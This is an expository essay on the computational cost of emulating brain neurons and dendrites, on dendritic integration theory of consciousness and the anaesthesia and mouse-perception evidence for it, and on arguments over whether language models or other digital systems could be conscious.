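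Memory is a bigger problem. At 10,000 synapses per neuron, the brain has 8.6 × 10¹⁴ synapses. Suppose each one takes a byte for its strength and about five bytes to identify the neuron its signals come from, since picking out one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits. The total is about 5 × 10¹⁵ bytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the brain's wiring would take about 65,000 processors, compared with 1,400 for the arithmetic. At 1,000 synapses per neuron, it would take 6,500. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the synaptic weights in his own brain simulation, so his program regenerated the anatomy at every time step instead.

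A computer also has to move the numbers from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. If every neuron had its own copy of the 8,104 parameters, at one byte each, the computer would have to read about 7 × 10¹⁷ bytes a second. An H100 can read about 3.3 × 10¹² bytes a second, so the reading alone would take about 200,000 of them. But neurons of the same type could share most of their parameters, and 8,104 bytes fit easily into the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic circuits. Running the emulation more slowly than a living brain would also reduce the data movement and arithmetic needed per second, though not the storage.

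Learning would also add computation. If each signal at a synapse triggered a 100-operation learning rule, Carlsmith's range for the number of signals implies another 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. That is at most a tenth of 10¹⁸, but the emulator may lack the information such a rule needs. In a real dendrite, changes in a synapse depend on the local voltage and on the calcium that enters nearby. The 8,104-parameter model was trained only on the spikes and the voltage at the cell body, so its internal values need not correspond to the local voltage or calcium.

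Most neurons are also simpler than the cell in the calculation. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of these are granule cells, which have only a few short dendrites. In Ujfalussy and colleagues' simulations, a single subunit was enough to model a granule cell well. If only the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons needed the 8,104-parameter model, they would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and the granule cells would add little. But the model imitates a rat cell, and Aizenbud and colleagues found human pyramidal neurons harder to predict, so the cortical figure may be too low.

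The arithmetic needed to simulate the known electrical complexity of dendrites is well within reach, though storing the wiring would take up a large part of one of the biggest clusters. A few thousand parameters per neuron are enough to capture how dendrites affect the simulated cell's spikes, which is comparable to the number of synapses a point-neuron model would have to include anyway. Chirimuuta argues that because even networks of point neurons need an extreme amount of computation at the scale of a brain, adding biological detail would make them impossible to run, but this does not follow for dendrites.

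Enough computing power would not by itself produce a working emulation. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. At the same number of operations per neuron, emulating the worm would take about 5 × 10⁹ operations a second, which a phone can do. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Researchers could not measure everything they needed to know about its cells.

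### Hardware closer to the brain

Engineers hope to reduce the power needed by building neuromorphic hardware, which works more like neurons. *Is the mind a program?* estimates that such hardware could use up to 10,000 times less power than ordinary processors. A reduction that large would cut the smallest emulator's power use from a megawatt to 100 watts, five times what the brain uses. But reductions of this size depend on the task, and nobody has demonstrated one for emulating cortical neurons.

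Chirimuuta notes that most neuromorphic designs copy only the brain's electrical signals, and most use conventional silicon. Some researchers have tried other materials, including artificial membranes with structures like ion channels. Organic devices can use little power, but they tend to be slow and unreliable, vary from one to the next, and lose stored data. Chirimuuta expects that only living tissue could reproduce everything the brain does, so she thinks a human-like artificial mind would have to come from synthetic biology, which she considers unrealistic to attempt at present. She does not rule out that digital networks have, or will have, a different form of intelligence.

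### The cost of chemistry

If dendrites don't make emulation infeasible, the case for infeasibility rests mainly on chemistry. Chirimuuta relies here on Cao's evidence, particularly that each neuron has many kinds of chemical sensor. She sees no efficient way to reproduce these chemical interactions without reproducing the chemistry itself. She says that researchers could estimate the resources needed to simulate chemical as well as electrical processing in a circuit, and so learn whether the obstacle is today's energy supply or a need for resources on a cosmic scale.

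Carlsmith cites rough estimates from 2008 by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that emulating the states of the brain's protein complexes would take 10²⁷ operations a second, and that emulating the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10⁴³. On H100 processors, the first would use about 700 terawatts, some 35 times humanity's total power use, which puts it out of reach for now. Hardware 1,000 times more efficient would cut that to 0.7 terawatts, the output of about 700 large nuclear reactors. Even on that hardware, emulating single molecules would use nearly 20 times the Sun's power output, so it is out of the question.

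An emulation may not need either. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it affects the signals that the cell sends to others, which include chemical signals as well as spikes. A model that reproduced all of these signals could omit or summarise everything else, just as the emulators summarise the currents in thousands of channels. Chirimuuta would ask whether a summary can be short when so many chemical signals interact. The NMDA receptor's magnesium block can be summarised briefly, but that receptor is a small part of what Cao describes.

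If a summary of the brain's chemistry needed 100 concentrations at each of 8.6 × 10¹⁴ synapses, with two operations to update each one, updating them every millisecond would take 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations a second. That is somewhat more than the peak of a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Many chemical processes are slow, and updating the concentrations ten times a second would take only 1.7 × 10¹⁸. Storing them would be harder. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about a million H100s, and even ten concentrations per synapse would fill 100,000. Whether an emulation that includes chemistry is feasible thus depends largely on how many chemical quantities at each synapse independently affect the signals that neurons send.

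## Dendrites as a proposed mechanism of consciousness

The complexity of dendrites and the computation needed to emulate them do not show whether dendrites matter to experience. A Purkinje cell in the cerebellum has one of the largest dendritic trees in the brain, with more than 100,000 synapses, but people who lose much of their cerebellum remain conscious. A theory linking dendrites to experience therefore has to explain what particular dendrites do that could matter. Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum tried to do this in 2020 with dendritic integration theory, which proposes that experience depends on whether the apical and basal dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal neurons can act together.

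The general idea is old. The anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal called pyramidal neurons "psychic cells" in 1899 (Suzuki and Aru, 2025, *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?*). In 1994, Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that awareness might correlate with the firing of large layer 5 cells that produce bursts and send their axons out of the cortex.

### From apical input to loops through the thalamus

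The theory treats each layer 5 cell as two compartments and proposes a chain of events:

1. Signals from the senses reach the basal dendrites, while signals from higher areas reach the apical tuft in layer 1. According to *Apical integration theory provides a neural basis for understanding disorganization and consciousness* (2026), 90% of the input to layer 1 comes from distant parts of the cortex, and it includes information about goals, expectations and mood.
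2. Apical input alone normally has little effect on the cell's firing. But even weak apical input can strengthen the output significantly if it arrives within 30 milliseconds of basal input. The two together produce the calcium spike that Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann found in slices, and the cell fires a burst.
3. The burst travels to other cortical areas and to the higher-order thalamus. The thalamus is a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex, and its higher-order parts get much of their input from the cortex rather than the senses.
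4. Those areas send signals back to layer 5 cells, so activity can keep circulating. The theory proposes that these brain-wide patterns of activity give rise to consciousness.

The second step requires the two compartments to be coupled, meaning that activity in the apical dendrite reaches the cell body. Coupling depends on metabotropic receptors, which set off chemical reactions inside the cell instead of opening a channel directly. The higher-order thalamus seems to control these receptors, so it may turn coupling on and off in the same cells that drive it.

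A small change in each cell could have a large effect on such a loop. If a pattern of activity keeps 90% of its strength each time it goes round, 59% is left after five rounds. If decoupling reduces that 90% to 50%, only 3% is left after five rounds, and the pattern effectively dies out.

Bachmann, Suzuki and Aru (2020), in *Dendritic Integration Theory*, use this mechanism to connect the state of consciousness with its contents, which researchers often study separately. The state is how conscious someone is, from dreamless sleep to full alertness, and the contents are what they experience, such as a smell or a face. They propose that the thalamus helps set the state by controlling the coupling, and that the contents depend on which cells receive matching apical and basal input. They also note that signals through the thalamus's widespread, non-sensory pathways reach the cortex 40 to 90 milliseconds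 later than sensory signals do, which they think fits the delay between a stimulus and awareness of it.

Supporters state the theory with varying strength. Closer To Truth's *Dendritic Integration Theory* quotes Suzuki and Larkum's hypothesis that the dendritic mechanism "is required for conscious perception". It also quotes Aru and others, who later wrote that consciousness is "heavily influenced by, or possibly even synonymous with" the integration of the two streams. If coupling is only required, a machine could have it without being conscious, but if coupling and consciousness are the same thing, any machine with the right coupling would be conscious.

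A related proposal gives the apical dendrite a different role. *Apical amplification* (2021) argues that apical input strengthens a cell's message without becoming part of it, as a volume control makes a song louder without changing the song. Under this proposal, apical input doesn't have to match what the basal dendrites receive. The proposal also gives a larger role to chemicals that regulate arousal and a smaller one to the thalamus.

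### Detecting a touch

Takahashi and colleagues published the main evidence about the contents of consciousness in 2016. They trained mice to report when something moved one of their whiskers, and varied the size of the movement. *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* (2025) describes how Takahashi's group imaged calcium in the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells in the barrel cortex and recorded spikes at the cell bodies with electrodes.

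In this task, a mouse can report a real whisker movement (a hit) or fail to report it (a miss). When the whisker doesn't move, the mouse can report nothing (a correct rejection) or report a movement anyway (a false alarm). Bursts that came from calcium events in the apical dendrites distinguished hits and false alarms from misses and correct rejections, so they tracked what the mouse reported rather than whether its whisker moved.

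The researchers then changed the dendritic activity to see whether it influenced the reports. According to *Dendritic Spikes in Sensory Perception* (2017), inhibiting the dendrites made the mice detect fewer movements, and activating them made the mice detect more and also caused more false alarms. *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness*, a 2019 paper by Aru, Suzuki and others, raises the bold possibility that these mice had an illusory experience of touch.

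The same results could come from mice that were simply readier to respond. Psychologists separate the two possibilities with a measure of sensitivity,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose that a mouse has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. Its sensitivity is 0 − (−1) = 1. If activating the dendrites raises the rates to 69% and 31%, the sensitivity is 0.5 − (−0.5), which is also 1. In this invented case, the mouse reports more touches but is no better at telling when one occurred. It might feel phantom touches, or it might have lowered its standard for responding. A mouse cannot say which.

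The bursts may also reflect the response rather than the perception, since the mouse makes a report in both hits and false alarms. *Burst control* (2021) notes that blocking the output of these cells to areas below the cortex reduced detection, as one would expect if the cells pass a decision on to the parts of the brain that produce movement. It calls the claims linking bursts with conscious perception "overreaching", but also exciting.

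The proposed timing has problems too. In experiments by the group behind the 2017 review, feedback arrived too late to coincide with the sensory input as the theory requires. *Thalamus enables active dendritic coupling of inputs arriving at different cortical layers* (2025) suggests a faster route. In rats, the synapses that bring sensory signals from the thalamus are densest in the part of the dendrite where calcium spikes start, and they help produce bursts in the first response to a stimulus. This could solve the timing problem, but a calcium spike would then be a less reliable sign that feedback from higher areas had arrived.

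Research on people can get closer to experience because people can describe what they perceived. Suzuki and Larkum (2017), in *Dendritic calcium spikes are clearly detectable at the cortical surface*, found that calcium spikes in animals contribute as much to the voltage at the cortical surface as synaptic input does, so researchers might be able to look for them in recordings from patients. *Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity* (2023) used a biophysical model to study an electrical signal that accompanies awareness of a sound. Its results were equally consistent with dendritic integration theory and apical amplification.

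### Losing consciousness

The evidence about conscious state comes mainly from anaesthesia. In 2020, Suzuki and Larkum used light from a small optical probe to depolarise the far apical dendrites of layer 5 cells in mice, imitating feedback from higher areas. They recorded electrical activity along the dendrites while the mice were awake and while they were anaesthetised.

In awake mice, the activity quickly reached the cell bodies and made the cells fire. Suzuki and Aru report that under anaesthesia with isoflurane, urethane, or a mixture of ketamine and xylazine, it weakened along the way and produced few spikes or none. Sensory input that arrives near the cell body can still make cortical neurons fire under anaesthesia, so a failure of coupling between the dendrites and the cell body would explain why anaesthetics disrupt feedback more than signals from the senses.

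ECN Berlin's *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* reports that Suzuki and Larkum also produced the decoupling without an anaesthetic, either by blocking the metabotropic receptors for glutamate and acetylcholine or by inactivating the higher-order thalamus. These tests support the theory's proposed mechanism for coupling, but they don't show that losing the coupling removes experience.

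Suzuki and Aru cite two other findings. Under several anaesthetics, layer 5 cells across the cortex began to fire in step with one another, while their apical dendrites fell out of step with their cell bodies. The change coincided with the loss and recovery of consciousness, and no other type of cell showed it. During sleep spindles, which are short bursts of brain waves in non-dreaming sleep, the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells followed the waves but the cell bodies did not. Layer 2/3 cells did not show this difference.

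All these results concern arousal. An anaesthetised mouse stops responding and moving, and the researchers infer that it has also stopped having experiences. The theory would face a harder test in states where experience continues without responsiveness. People often report vivid dreams after ketamine, and if their layer 5 cells were decoupled while they dreamed, coupling could not be necessary for experience. Suzuki and Larkum's mice received ketamine with a sedative, so their result does not show whether ketamine alone decouples the cells. Dreaming sleep offers a similar test, since the theory implies that the cells should be coupled during dreams.

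Stimulating the thalamus has partly restored consciousness in anaesthetised monkeys and in minimally conscious patients. Redinbaugh and colleagues found that the monkeys' level of consciousness varied with activity in the central thalamus and the deep layers of the cortex. Nobody has yet shown that the stimulation works by coupling layer 5 dendrites to their cell bodies, and Suzuki and Aru leave this to future studies. They also acknowledge evidence against any theory that puts consciousness mainly in the cortex. Cats and rats without a cortex behave much like intact animals, and epilepsy patients have stayed conscious after surgeons removed large parts of their cortex. Suzuki and Aru still think the cortex is probably involved in at least some kinds of consciousness.

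### What current AI systems lack

In *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023) used the theory in a three-part argument that large language models are not conscious and probably won't be soon. These models are artificial networks trained on huge amounts of text.

The first concerns input. Animals perceive the part of the world that matters to their bodies and goals, while a language model receives only coded text. Aru and colleagues accept that engineers could add other inputs, and many current systems already process images and sound. But they argue that extra data would not create a subject to whom the data matter. A person in a flotation tank receives almost no sensory input but stays conscious.

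The second part concerns architecture. Language models have nothing like a neuron with two compartments, a central thalamus, or the systems that control arousal. Aru and colleagues describe them as stacks of layers through which signals travel forward. The contrast is a little less sharp than this description suggests, because a language model reads back each word it produces, and its layers multiply signals together, which lets context strengthen or weaken them. But its units have no switch that couples or decouples context and input, and it has no loop like the one through the thalamus.

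The third part concerns life. Living cells constantly maintain themselves and die if their chemistry stops. A language model loses nothing comparable when someone shuts it down. Aru and colleagues suggest that consciousness might be like the Krebs cycle, a series of reactions by which cells get energy from food. A computer can simulate the cycle, but the simulation doesn't supply a cell with energy. They don't claim that consciousness is impossible in software or that only living things can have it.

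The architectural argument is the only one that depends on dendritic integration theory, and engineers could remove the difference it describes. A unit with two compartments can follow a rule such as

output = b · (1 + 2ca)

where b is the firing rate that basal input alone would produce, a is the apical input, from 0 to 1, and c is 1 if the compartments are coupled and 0 if they are not. Suppose that b is 10 spikes a second when there is a sensory signal:

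| State | Basal rate (b) | Apical input (a) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Coupled | 10 | 1 | 30 |
| Coupled | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Decoupled | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The rule reproduces the main pattern, in which apical input amplifies a sensory response but does little by itself, and decoupling removes the amplification without blocking the sensory signal. In a network, each unit would need a second weighted sum for its apical input, and the units would need to share a variable c that a simulated thalamus could control.

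Researchers have already built a much more realistic version, the 2025 model of perceptual awareness. It simulates layer 5 cells with calcium events in their apical dendrites, connected to a simulated thalamus that helps them fire in bursts. It reproduces Takahashi and colleagues' results on touch detection. Because the model runs on a computer, the coupling and at least part of the proposed loop do not require living tissue.

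If the theory is correct, it gives designers an architectural requirement. Present-day language models don't meet it, but a digital system could. Experiments in which the coupling appears and disappears in a living brain cannot show whether meeting the requirement would be enough to make such a system conscious.

### Biological computation

Borjan Milinkovic and Aru argue that better architecture on a digital computer may not be enough. They set out their case in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), and Milinkovic explains it at greater length in a recorded talk, *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*. The argument runs as follows:

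1. A digital computer separates a program from the machine that runs it. Its instruction set, the list of basic operations that a program can use, hides the circuits underneath, so the same program can run on different hardware.
2. A brain doesn't have this separation, because changing its physical parts changes what it computes.
3. Consciousness may depend on the kind of computation that brains do.
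4. If it does, a conscious machine would need that kind of computation too, though not necessarily living cells.

Milinkovic and Aru describe three properties that make brains different. The first is hybrid computation, which combines discrete events such as spikes with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry. Dendrites are one of Milinkovic's main examples, because they combine many continuous signals into local spikes and their response depends on the order of past inputs. He also cites neurons that do not spike, whose smoothly varying voltage can carry more information per second than a series of spikes.

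The second property is that the brain's scales are inseparable. Ion channels, dendrites, circuits and whole-brain activity influence one another, and no single level contains the algorithm. Milinkovic and colleagues have measured this with a statistic called dynamical independence. Two scales are independent if small-scale detail doesn't improve a prediction of the large-scale pattern made from its own past. The more that detail improves the prediction, the more integrated the scales are.

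They found more integration in wakefulness than under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon, while ketamine sometimes preserved or increased it. Integration was also high at the start of sleep, but low in deep sleep and in REM sleep, when people dream most vividly. The REM result suggests that the measure tracks wakefulness better than experience, although the ketamine result suggests the opposite.

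The third property is metabolic grounding, meaning that limited energy shapes how the brain computes. For instance, some neurons fire faster by adjusting their potassium channels instead of adding sodium channels, because this uses less energy per spike. Milinkovic and Aru think that separate levels would require too much energy for a brain, and that evolution therefore reused the same processes at several scales.

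The hybrid property doesn't by itself prevent digital computers from simulating brains. A biophysical model already combines continuous voltages with discrete spikes, and a computer only needs small enough time steps and precise enough numbers to run it. Carlsmith collected estimates that a neuron's voltage has 6 to 7 bits of precision. A computer that stores the voltage in 16 bits can distinguish 512 times as many values as a 7-bit signal can, so its rounding errors are far smaller than the neuron's own noise. Milinkovic replies that a digital system only approximates continuity while a brain really has it. That is true, but this difference concerns what physically happens in the system, not what it can compute.

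Whether scales can be separated is partly a matter of degree. The success of the emulators suggests that a neuron's spikes can be predicted over a few seconds without modeling the lower levels, though probably not over days.

The metabolic claim explains why brains developed their organisation but doesn't show that a mind needs it. A machine with plenty of power could have the same organisation without the energy shortage that produced it. Milinkovic and Aru answer that energy limits are part of the computation itself, so a machine would need similar constraints. It is hard to see how evidence from living brains could support this, because all of them have limited energy.

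The third step in the argument matters most, and Milinkovic and Aru present it as a conditional. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025), crediting the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, asks why this should be true of consciousness when it isn't true of many other things the body does, such as controlling movement. The same neurons and dendrites help to control an arm, and engineers can control a robotic arm with digital computers. Milinkovic and Aru need a reason to think that experience is different. In the talk, Milinkovic says that the three properties are at best necessary for consciousness, that the list is incomplete, and that having all three might not be enough.

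### The premise that adds living tissue

To conclude from dendritic integration theory that only living things can be conscious, one must also assume that the coupling produces experience only when living cells carry it out. Seth comes closest to defending this premise, though *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* (2026) describes him as proposing "substrate flexibility", the view that consciousness might exist in different materials without being independent of material altogether. Block's version of the premise doesn't mention life, but the receptors that couple the dendrites could be among the subcomputational mechanisms that he thinks may matter.

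Most of the researchers who proposed the theory do not assert the premise outright. Aru, Larkum and Shine ask researchers to take the possibility seriously, and Milinkovic and Aru say they are not making a "biology or nothing" argument. Supporters of integrated information theory rule out conscious software for a different reason. They argue that software lacks the physical cause-and-effect power their theory requires, though suitable hardware could have it without being alive.

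A defender of the premise also has to show why the difference between a simulated process and a living one matters. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) points out that the two can differ physically and still perform a similar function, so a physical difference alone does not show that biology is necessary.

*Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), by Albert Gidon, Aru and Larkum, argues against the idea that the right computation is enough for consciousness. The researchers simulated a brain of five neurons, all of which fired when the simulated subject saw green light. They recorded each neuron's voltage as it fired, then showed the green light again with a device attached to each neuron that would inject current if the voltage departed from the recording.

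The voltages matched the recording, so the devices injected nothing, and the neurons affected one another exactly as before. But if the light had been red, the devices would have forced the neurons to respond as if it were green. The system could no longer respond differently to different inputs, so by the usual definition it no longer performed the same computation. If consciousness depends on computation, then attaching devices that do nothing could change or remove an experience. Gidon and colleagues find this paradoxical and take it as a reason to doubt that computation gives rise to consciousness.

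A functionalist could accept the result and say that experience, like fragility, depends partly on what a system would do in other circumstances. A glass wrapped in padding is harder to break, even if nobody ever drops it. A functionalist who finds this implausible for experience could say instead that only the causes and effects that actually occur matter. The devices would then make no difference to experience, but the functionalist would need another way to avoid concluding that a rock passing through a series of states performs the same computation as a brain.

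Even if the argument succeeds, it does little to support the premise about living tissue. The researchers point out that they could attach the same kind of device to living neurons, with the same effect on the computation. The argument would then show that computation is not enough for consciousness in a computer or a brain, but not that living cells supply what is missing. Their simulated neurons also have only one compartment each, so the argument does not depend on dendrites.
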